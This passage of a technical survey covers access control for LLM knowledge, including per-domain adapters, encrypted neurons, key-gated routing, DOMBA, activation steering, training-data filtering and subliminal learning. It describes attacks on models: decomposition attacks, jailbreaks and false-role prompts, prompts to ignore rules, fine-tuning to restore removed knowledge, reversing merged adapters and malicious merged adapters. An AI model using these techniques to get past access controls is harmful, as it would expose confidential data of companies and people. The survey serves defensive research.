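Of 200 failures that remained with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 101 occurred because the plan included more detail than the task required. Only 23 involved inference or an unforeseen effect of the recipient's situation. For instance, the agent told a hospital that was owed money about a "medical hardship", which the hospital could look up in its own records.

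All of these decisions are predictions by a language model, and no program enforces them, so the agent can depart from the list of approved information. PrivacyFlow therefore has the weaknesses of a content filter, although it considers the recipient and the situation, which most filters ignore. It can catch inferences that the model predicts, but it will miss those that depend on something only the recipient knows.

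### Why permissions on single tools cannot solve the problem

A permission check evaluates one document at a time, but the employee drew her conclusion from documents d₁, d₂ and d₃ together with what she already knew. Each check gave the right answer, and changing how the system checks d₁ alone cannot account for d₂ and d₃. If every tool has its own permissions, no single tool has the information needed to detect the inference.

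In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash described an access rule that depends on what a person has already read. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after opening them she may not open a competitor's. This works because the firm can list the competitors in advance. In general, there are too many combinations of documents to list, since even thirty documents have more than a billion. The rule also fails if two consultants share what they have read.

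Tallam, of the company Kamiwaza AI, calls the general case "genuinely unsolved". She writes the task as r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ), where the d's are permitted sources, f is what the agents do with them and r is the result, and asks whether the user may have r. When f is a language model, nobody can specify what it will conclude. The agents may also choose their sources as they work, so the sources aren't known when the job starts, and the user may never learn what they were. As evidence that the danger is practical, Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into individually harmless tasks that together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

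*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and reaches a similar judgment, naming limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in the field. Tallam proposes recording which sources contributed to each result, forbidding particular combinations, and tracing how one result led to another. These measures help an investigator afterwards and enforce existing rules, but they do not discover a dangerous combination that nobody expected.

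Dwork's proof suggests that the general problem has no complete solution, because no system can know everything a reader already knows. Protecting one particular secret is easier. The lawyers running the merger can look for open documents that would reveal it, and the company can hide the visitor list and book the boardroom under another name until it announces the deal. Reception staff will then have to telephone to find out who is expected. An employee who notices that the visitor list has disappeared will still learn something, though much less than the four names from Alder would have told her.

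## Restricting who can use knowledge stored in the weights

A company may fine-tune a model on its confidential files instead of having the model look them up for each question. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici argue in *DOMBA* (2025) that fine-tuning can teach a model the company's vocabulary and style, which a few retrieved passages may fail to do. But a model fine-tuned on the payroll file and the merger plan uses the same weights to answer every user, and it fetches no document whose permissions the application could check. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues warn in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) that a company's access controls can then break down completely. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025), call leaks of confidential data to unauthorized users a critical security risk of fine-tuning.

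Some remedies keep the restricted weights away from unauthorized users, either by not loading them or by encrypting them. Others leave all the knowledge in the model and rely on training or steering to make it withhold what the user isn't authorized to learn.

### A model or an adapter for each domain

The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each access level. A model trained only on the payroll file cannot reveal the merger, but each model then learns from less text. Segal and colleagues tested this with recipes for ten kinds of dish, treating each kind as an access level. A single model trained on all the recipes had a perplexity of 15.6 on new ones, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15.6 equally likely tokens. The separate models did worse, averaging 27.9.

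Training a small adapter for each domain takes much less compute than training a whole model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W.

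The company can train one adapter on the payroll file and another on the merger plan. An ordinary program loads the payroll adapter when the payroll officer logs in, and gives the employee the base model with no adapter. This is as reliable as checking permissions before a document search, because an adapter that the program has not loaded cannot influence the answer.

Jayaraman and colleagues propose testing such systems with a measure they call access advantage, which compares how the model performs on a domain with and without access to that domain. One version, the utility gap index, uses accuracy. If the model answers 80% of payroll questions correctly with the payroll adapter and 30% without it, the gap is 50 points. Another version, the domain distinguishability index, uses membership inference, an attack that estimates from a model's confidence whether a particular text was in its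 training data.

A large gap shows that the adapter adds something unauthorized users lack. A gap near zero could mean that everyone has the knowledge or that the adapter never learned it. Both measures are averages, so a system could score well and still reveal one important salary.

Adapters also enforce only the divisions the company made in its training data. If the payroll officer is responsible for two of the six warehouses, an adapter trained on the whole payroll file also gives her access to payroll data for the other four.

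### Removable experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from larger removable parts. In this mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a router picks a few experts to process each token. One developer usually trains all the experts in such a model together on all the data, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains one expert on their own computers, and nobody else sees the data.

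Experts trained in isolation tend to diverge until they no longer work together. To prevent this, every owner starts with the same public model, freezes it, and trains a new expert alongside the public one. Each expert learns to work with the public expert and so, indirectly, with the others.

The router has a vector rᵢ for each expert. This vector starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents and is adjusted during that owner's training. For a token whose internal representation is x, the router computes the score rᵢ · x for each expert and uses the experts with the highest scores. If the owner of the merger plan withdraws it, the company deletes the expert trained on the plan and that expert's rᵢ. No other part of the model was trained on the plan, so the company doesn't need to retrain the model, and nothing derived from the plan remains in it.

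Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets standing in for closed data, including news, code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored 41% higher in relative terms than the public model alone. It also outperformed earlier methods of merging separately trained models by 10.1% on average.

The removal guarantee has two gaps. First, if a lawyer pasted part of the merger plan into another department's files, that department's expert may have learned it too. Second, in an optional last step, the developer adjusts all the router's weights together using public documents that resemble each owner's closed data. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining weights may still retain a faint trace of what that owner's data were about.

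An expert can also repeat its training text to anyone allowed to use the expert. Shi and colleagues suggest that owners who worry about this use differential privacy when training their experts.

### Encrypted neurons

A company can restrict access by not loading an adapter only if it controls the computer running the model. Someone who downloads the whole model can load whatever it contains. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by encrypting parts of the model before release. In its example, a hospital needs to use a model for diagnosis but should not be able to use it to write code.

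The developer estimates which neurons, the model's small computing units, matter most for each task, then encrypts them with a fast conventional cipher. The developer encrypts the cipher's keys with attribute-based encryption, under policies such as "the institution is a hospital and has a licence". The hospital's attributes let it decrypt only the keys for diagnosis. The neurons that the hospital cannot decrypt contain random-looking numbers that would disrupt the rest of the model, so the software detects this randomness and removes those neurons.

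In tests, accuracy fell below 25% on forbidden tasks and fell by less than 2% on permitted ones. When coding was forbidden, the success rate for generating malicious code fell from 59% to 15%. Attempts to extract personal details from the training data succeeded less than 5% of the time. Every customer can download the same encrypted model, and changing permissions requires only a new key of a few bytes.

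Wang and colleagues prove that nobody can read an encrypted neuron without the right key, and that two customers cannot pool their keys to unlock a task that neither is allowed to use. The proof does not show that the encrypted neurons contain all the knowledge needed for a task. The same neurons also often serve several tasks, which they name as a main difficulty of their approach. The method is therefore better suited to restricting a broad skill than a single fact, because a model that usually fails to write useful code has largely lost that skill, while revealing even one salary in twenty is still a leak.

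*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a way to release one set of weights that contains a private capability. A key lists which of the model's components to swap to switch the capability on. In a test with Spanish as the private capability, the model rearranged with the key performed about as well as a model with a LoRA adapter 1% of the model's size. For a billion-parameter model, the key was nearly 1,000 times smaller than the adapter. But a developer can keep an adapter off a customer's computer, whereas these released weights already contain everything except the right arrangement, so their security depends on how hard it is to find that arrangement or recover the capability by other means.

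### A key that a router recognizes

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, which also uses keys, but to select an adapter rather than to decrypt anything. The company trains one adapter on its original files and a "defended" adapter on a copy with names, dates and other personal details masked. An authorized user's prompt begins with a secret key of 20 letters and digits. The company's software turns the key into a single token that a small neural network, the router, is trained to recognize. If the router detects the token, the system loads the adapter that can reveal the details. Otherwise it loads the defended one.

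The key is therefore a learned trigger, although it controls which weights the system loads and not just how a single model behaves. The revealing adapter is stored unencrypted on the server, so anyone who copies it can use it without the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy assume an attacker can only send prompts and read answers.

Under that assumption, the lock works well. The router examines only the first position in the prompt, and the model processes text from left to right, so later text cannot change the router's decision. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks and slightly altered keys, and the router chose the intended adapter every time. They also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the model's vocabulary in the first position, and only the key activated the revealing adapter.

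LOCKET needed that second test because its router is a neural network, and training alone does not guarantee that it will reject every other token. A conventional program could compare the key with a stored copy and load the right adapter without this uncertainty. The useful part of LOCKET is the separation of the adapters, and a company can keep adapters separate and control access to them with an ordinary login.

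To measure leakage, the researchers removed a name from a training document and had the model choose among 50 candidates. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, five models chose correctly 23% to 66% of the time with the key and 5% to 12% without it. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time. Some of the success without the key may come from context, since a case about Ukraine makes a Ukrainian name more likely.

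An attack that generated 15,000 texts from a small Llama model recovered 46 true personal details with the key and 3 without it. Membership inference was harder to prevent. An attacker without the key could still tell better than chance which cases had been in the training data, because the defended adapter had learned from the same documents with only the personal details masked. Training the defended adapter with differential privacy instead reduced the attack's accuracy to chance.

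### Two models that must agree

Segal and colleagues' system, DOMBA, trains two submodels that together cover all the data. The company divides its access levels into two groups, and each submodel trains on one group. To choose each word, DOMBA combines the submodels' probabilities so that a word is likely only if both give it a high probability. Both submodels learn ordinary English and the company's style, so the system can still write in them. If only one has learned a secret, the other gives it a low probability, so the secret is unlikely to appear in the output.

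Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that submodel i gives to token t, and let G(pᵢ) be the geometric mean of its probabilities over all n tokens, found by multiplying them together and taking the nth root. The relative probability of t is

rᵢ(t) = pᵢ(t) / G(pᵢ).

DOMBA takes the smaller of the two relative probabilities for each token, then divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1:

p(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σ min(r₁(t′), r₂(t′)),

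where the sum runs over all tokens t′.

Suppose the system has to complete the sentence "The company will buy …" and only ten firms are possible answers. Submodel 1 was trained on the merger plan and submodel 2 was not.

| | Alder | Each of the other nine firms |
|---|---|---|
| Submodel 1, probability | 82% | 2% |
| Submodel 2, probability | 10% | 10% |
| Submodel 1, relative probability | 28.3 | 0.69 |
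| Submodel 2, relative probability | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0.69 |
| DOMBA, probability | 13.9% | 9.6% |

An ordinary average of the two submodels would have given Alder 46%. DOMBA gives it 13.9%, close to the 10% from a model with no information about the merger.

Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as the ratio of its relative probabilities under two models. The token "Alder" has an exposure of 28.3 under submodel 1, compared with submodel 2, and 1.4 under DOMBA. They prove that no other way of combining the two submodels gives a lower maximum exposure over the two of them. In their tests, the highest exposure was 4.69 with DOMBA and 13 billion with an ordinary average.

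The answers still give a small hint, however. In the example, an employee who asked the same question several hundred times and counted the answers would notice that Alder came up most often, so the company would still need to limit repeated questions.

So far nobody can learn the secrets, even people entitled to them. To serve the payroll officer, the company copies the submodel that has not learned from the payroll file and fine-tunes the copy on that file. Both of her submodels can then answer questions about pay, but only one has learned about the merger.

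Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on the recipes and on reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level. They used a small model from 2018 because newer ones would already have contained information about the films. They also planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each level's training data and measured how likely a model was to produce it for someone without access. A score of 1 means no sign of memorization, and each further point means the phrase ranks twice as high among all phrases of that length. Each cell gives the figure for recipes first, then the figure for films.

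| Model | Perplexity on text the user may read | Planted-phrase score |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 14.5 / 28.0 |
| One model per access level | 27.9 / 54.2 | Not needed |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 2.9 / 2.4 |

DOMBA generated text almost as well as the unrestricted model and protected most of the secrets. An attack that tried to tell real film cast members from substitutes scored 0.62 against DOMBA and 0.83 against the unrestricted model, where guessing would score 0.5.

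The method takes about twice as much computation to run as a single model, and it requires that the two groups of data share no secrets. Segal and colleagues expect most organizations to meet this condition because their documents cover many separate topics. A merger is a likely exception, because the legal, finance and personnel departments all write about it. If their files end up in both groups, both submodels learn the secret and predict it. The company would have to put the files of every department that deals with the merger into the same group, which could leave little data for the other.

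### Models that withhold what they have learned

The remaining methods keep all the knowledge in a single model and rely on its learned behaviour to restrict what it reveals. SudoLM (2024) trains a model to use certain knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, replaces the key with a subtle change in the wording of the query, which the system adds according to who is asking. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to work through the user's permissions before answering.

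Two methods from 2026 try to control that behaviour from inside the model without retraining it. When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces recognizably different activations when it comes with different permissions. For each permission, they average the activations from sample questions and call the result an anchor.

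When a user asks a question, the system measures how far the activations h are from the anchor c for that user's permission. If the distance is small, the model answers normally. If it is very large, the system refuses. In between, it moves the activations toward the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors cⱼ of permissions she lacks:

h′ = h + 0.6(c − h) − 0.02 Σ(cⱼ − h).

Suppose a single number replaces the list, with the employee's anchor at 0, the director's at 10 and the activation at 4. The new value is 4 − 2.4 − 0.12 = 1.48, which is much closer to the employee's anchor.

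Zhang and colleagues tested three models on invented questions for five departments. Prompts that claimed a false role succeeded about 90% of the time against models without access rules, about 29% against models with the rules in their instructions, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering made answers 10% to 25% slower.

It is unclear how much the pull toward the anchor contributes. Zhang and colleagues found a violation rate of 1.3% both at the strength they chose and with the pull switched off. They also did not fine-tune the models on any department's secrets, so the test shows whether a model keeps to topics suited to a department, which is easier than concealing a salary it has memorized.

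Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, narrow the intervention. They found that permissions affect only a few directions in the activations. In one model with 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small correction for each permission and applies it only along such directions. In symbols,

h′ = h + αRᵀ(WRh + b − Rh),

where R picks out the chosen directions, W and b are the learned correction for the user's permission, and α sets its strength.

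The researchers used medical records and gave each of four job roles four levels of access. The table shows how often answers disclosed restricted information and, as an F1 score, how well they conveyed the permitted facts. ControlNet is an earlier steering method.

| What restricts the model | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | F1 | Leakage, Qwen2.5 7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
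| Access rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

PERMIT clearly prevents leaks better than instructions do. When prompts told the Llama model to ignore its rules or claimed administrator rights, leakage was 1.0% with PERMIT and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. But the restricted facts were in documents placed in the model's context, so an application could have prevented these leaks without steering by removing the forbidden fields beforehand. The results don't show how well PERMIT would restrict knowledge in the weights, where a company doesn't have that option. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls.

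### Stolen keys, copied weights and further training

Under any of these methods, someone who steals the payroll officer's login can get whatever she could get. The company can limit the damage by cancelling her access. If adapters stay on the company's server, the server can stop loading hers immediately. With LOCKET, the company replaces the key and briefly retrains the router, without changing the adapters. With SECNEURON, a customer who has already decrypted some neurons can keep a copy of them and use it even after the keys change.

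The methods differ more when an intruder copies the files themselves. These outcomes follow from the designs.

| Method | What an intruder who copies the files obtains |
|---|---|
| One adapter or expert per domain | Every domain stored on that machine |
| SECNEURON | Only the neurons for which the machine has keys |
| LOCKET | Every adapter, with no need for a key |
| DOMBA | Both submodels, and each reveals its own secrets when run alone |
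| Steering (PERMIT and activation anchors) | The original model, without the steering |

Someone who has only part of a model might also try to restore the rest by further training. If the merger adapter is missing, training on public text will not reveal that Alder is the partner, because the remaining weights never contained that fact. A general skill is easier to restore. A customer whose copy of a SECNEURON model cannot write code could train it on the large amount of public code.

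Models trained to withhold knowledge unless given a key are the most vulnerable to further training, because the knowledge is still in their weights. Fine-tuning can restore even knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Withholding methods therefore make sense only when the company runs the model itself and users can only send it prompts.

### Ten departments and 1,023 combinations

Many people have rights to more than one domain. With three departments, say payroll, legal and sales, a person may have access to any one, any two or all three, which makes seven combinations. Each department is either included or not, and the empty combination needs no adapter, so n departments give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten departments.

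By Shaaban and Elmahallawy's figures, one adapter for a small Llama model took about 1.2 hours to train on one processor and occupied 22.6 megabytes. Ten adapters would need 12 hours and 226 megabytes. Separate adapters for all 1,023 combinations would need at least 51 days and 23 gigabytes, and larger models would need much more. Updates are the greater burden because each department belongs to 512 of the combinations. If the payroll department had to withdraw one document, the company would have to retrain 512 adapters.

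A company needs only the combinations its staff actually have, which is at most 200 for 200 employees. But every new project team or change of duties may create another.

The company could instead train ten adapters and merge the ones each user may use. The simplest way to merge them is to average their weights, which takes almost no time but can damage what each adapter has learned. If the payroll adapter raises a certain weight by 0.4 and the legal adapter lowers it by 0.2, the merged adapter raises it by 0.1, which matches neither change. *PermDoRA* (2026) studies this interference and compares merging with running the permitted adapters separately and averaging their outputs. Averaging the outputs preserves more of what the adapters have learned, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of adapters, so a user with rights to all ten departments would wait about ten times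 as long unless the company used ten times as many processors.

FlexOlmo offers a better compromise, because its router sends each token to only a few experts, and the company can add or remove experts without retraining. But each private expert trains only alongside the public one, so the router never learns to choose between private experts, such as those for payroll and legal. Shi and colleagues compensate by slightly lowering the scores of all the private experts.

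Merging can also leak knowledge, because a merged adapter contains both departments' knowledge, and a program that loads it for someone with rights to only one department exposes the other's. Someone who can copy adapter files can also undo the merging. In the example, an employee with the payroll adapter and the merged one can double the merged value and subtract the payroll value, 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, to get the legal department's change. Repeating this for every weight recovers all the legal adapter's changes.

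A merged component may also be malicious. Shaaban and Elmahallawy cite an attack called Merger-as-a-Stealer, in which an attacker supplies a model trained to extract personal information. Once a company merges it with a benign model, the attacker can get the information by prompting the merged model. A company that accepts adapters or experts from outside has to trust their makers as well as its own permission checks.

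A single document store serves all 1,023 combinations because the application checks each passage against the user's rights. The application can also apply finer rules, such as limiting a payroll officer to two warehouses. The company can keep salaries and merger terms in the store and use fine-tuning for knowledge that every user may have, such as how the company writes its letters.

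## Leaving data out of training

Leaving a document out of training is the strictest read restriction, because the model never sees the document, no matter who is asking. The imaginary company can easily leave out the merger plan, but a developer who trains on web text must first find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

Exclusion matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without the developer's safeguards and train further.

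### Filtering the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for text that might help someone make biological weapons. It has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, as about 92% do.
2. A small language model, which the researchers trained on labelled examples, judges the remaining documents and discards those it scores as too risky.

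The second stage took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model, because the classifier is small and reads only about one document in twelve.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens.

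The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models had to rate each option without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer.

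The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge.

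O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much. It is less than 0.1% of the tokens used in the original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting suitable text than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than models trained without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents but can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the training data.

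### The same knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Leaving data out of training controls only what the model stores in its weights, so a company that excludes the merger plan from training still has to keep it out of the employee's context.

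The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when the summary was in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

An attacker can still give the model a hazardous passage that was left out of its training, but the damage may be limited, because anyone who can find the passage can read it without a model. The model's ability to use text it wasn't trained on can also help a provider that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider could leave hazardous knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and let the model search that database only for trusted users. An ordinary permission check would then control who can use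 the knowledge.

### Training against the excluded text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the removed documents to make the knowledge harder to relearn. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents.

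An ordinary step changes the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) The extra step, called gradient ascent, increases the loss. If θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the two steps are, in simplified form:

- on the retained text, θ becomes θ − η∇L
- on the medical text, θ becomes θ + cη∇L

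The number c sets the strength of the suppression, and was 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive. They counted how many tokens each one needed to match a model trained on everything at predicting other PubMed papers. The table also includes RMU, an unlearning method they applied to the filtered model after training.

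| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

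The advantage grew with model size, and the largest model predicted non-medical text almost as well as one trained on all the data. Its performance on biology questions dropped slightly more than it would have with filtering alone.

These amounts are all small; even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model read in training. The figures aren't directly comparable with the much better-looking ones in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialized questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the text of medical papers, which also depends on vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and they do not claim that the trend would continue in larger models or for dangerous subjects.

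DETER also does not strictly exclude data, because the model processes the documents that are supposed to be withheld from it. That may be acceptable for a broad subject like medicine, but it would be a poor way to protect the merger plan. If training made "Alder" much less likely than nine similar firms as the answer to "The company will buy …", the gap could reveal that Alder is the target.

### Working out what was removed

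Even after a filter removes the documents that state a fact, the remaining ones may contain hints about it. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to use what it learned in training when none of that material is in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin replies in German. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

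In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no training document stated. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, meaningless names such as "City 50337". For each city, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples that gave only the city's distance and compass direction from known places, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney.

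The city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not just guess a city near one of them, and added small errors to the distances.

When asked which city the name stood for, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had worked out to answer other questions. When asked to choose the typical food of City 50337 from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%. It did this without any of the distances in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

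The city test was one of five tasks. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Hidden information | What the training examples showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The identity of a city | Distances and directions | Named the city 56% of the time |
| How often a coin lands heads | Single coin flips | Rarely stated 70% or 80% correctly, but leaned the right way in 22 of 24 trained models |
| A rule such as "add 14" | Numbers before and after the rule | Stated most simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
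| Which two of five rules were in use | Numbers before and after an unnamed rule | Better than guessing, but poor |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables are odd or even | Gave the correct value a probability of 80% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. The researchers still thought that models of that time were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way, because it would take far more complex reasoning. They had also made the tasks easier than real life by training the models on thousands of examples about one narrow subject, without the irrelevant text that fills ordinary training data.

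In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found almost no such ability in a test that seems simpler. They trained a model on facts about invented people with names like "BlissfulHarbor", such as one person's birth year and the fact that a second person was born in the same year. They then asked the model for the second person's birth year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-2-13B, an openly available model.

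| What the model had to combine | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years, to tell whether they match | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| One birth year and a "same year" link, to find the other birth year | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two "same year" links, to tell whether a third holds | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text barely helped, and neither did training the model on worked examples of the same kind of reasoning. The model had learned the individual facts, since it could repeat more than 90% of them, but it did not combine two of them when the task required both.

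The two studies are compatible. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model thousands of clues that all pointed to a city it already knew well, so training could gradually tie the new name to Paris. Hu and colleagues used weaker models and gave them a single link between two people the models had never encountered.

The merger resembles the second case. Only three documents pointed to Alder, so a model fine-tuned on them would probably not output the fact of the purchase unprompted, although an assistant with all three in its context could infer it immediately. The city experiment is more relevant to a scientific subject that thousands of papers touch on indirectly. Even with such a subject, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance when they had to rate each answer separately, so any remaining hints were not enough for a model of that size to infer the answers.

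Later tests had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other invented chatbots, then showed it sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. It identified Pangolin from replies in German. It mostly failed to identify the other two, one of which preferred words starting with vowels, while the other always answered yes-or-no questions wrongly.

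Models seem better at picking up a general pattern than at naming a particular thing. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several such findings from 2025. In one, a model trained on insecure code could describe the code it wrote as insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were living in that century. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that today's models may infer more than these figures show.

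### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers prompted a teacher to prefer a colour and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers often became more likely to name that colour, or a related one, as its favourite.

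In the original experiments, this worked only when the teacher and student had the same starting weights. An imaginary model with two weights, w and v, shows why. Both weights start at 0. The strength of some trait is w, and the model's output on an unrelated number task is 2w + v. When the teacher acquires the trait, its w rises to 1 and its output on the number task becomes 2.

The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the output of 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so w moves twice as far as v. The student outputs 2 when w = 0.8 and v = 0.4, which gives it 80% of the trait. In a student with different starting weights, the trait might depend on weights that have no effect on the number task, so learning the numbers would not change the trait.

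*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) examines the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognize digits even though nobody had trained its digit outputs. The paper attributes this to the starting weights that the two networks shared, which meant the teacher's signals had the same meaning in both.

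Later results conflict on how strict the condition is. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that students recovered much of a teacher's improvement on one coding test when both came from the same original model. Two teachers without a compatible common ancestor passed on nothing, although one had improved far more. But *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a trait that passed between two models from different developers that shared only a tokenizer. Sharing starting weights made no difference. The paper explains that models trained on similar text come to represent tokens in similar ways, which gives traits another way to pass between models.

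Subliminal learning differs from deducing a fact, as in the city experiment, where anyone with a map could use the distances to find Paris. A reader could not infer the teacher's favourite colour from its numbers, which affect a student only because the student's weights resemble the teacher's. The subliminal learning experiments transferred preferences and skills, not a particular fact such as the name of a merger partner.

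A developer can guard against deduction by searching the training data for hints and removing them. This does not help against subliminal learning, because the numbers look harmless to any reader or filter, so the developer has to know which model wrote the text. For example, a developer who has removed hazardous documents should be wary of adding text from a related model that was trained on them.

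### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also misclassify text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A developer who relaxes a filter to keep more useful text will also let more hazardous text through.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and other colleagues introduced in 2024, tolerates such mistakes better. The developer trains on everything but directs hazardous knowledge into a reserved set of weights, then deletes those weights. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which treats three kinds of text differently:

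- For text labelled hazardous, training changes only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled safe, the program sets the reserved weights to zero while the model reads, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For text with no clear label, training changes all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

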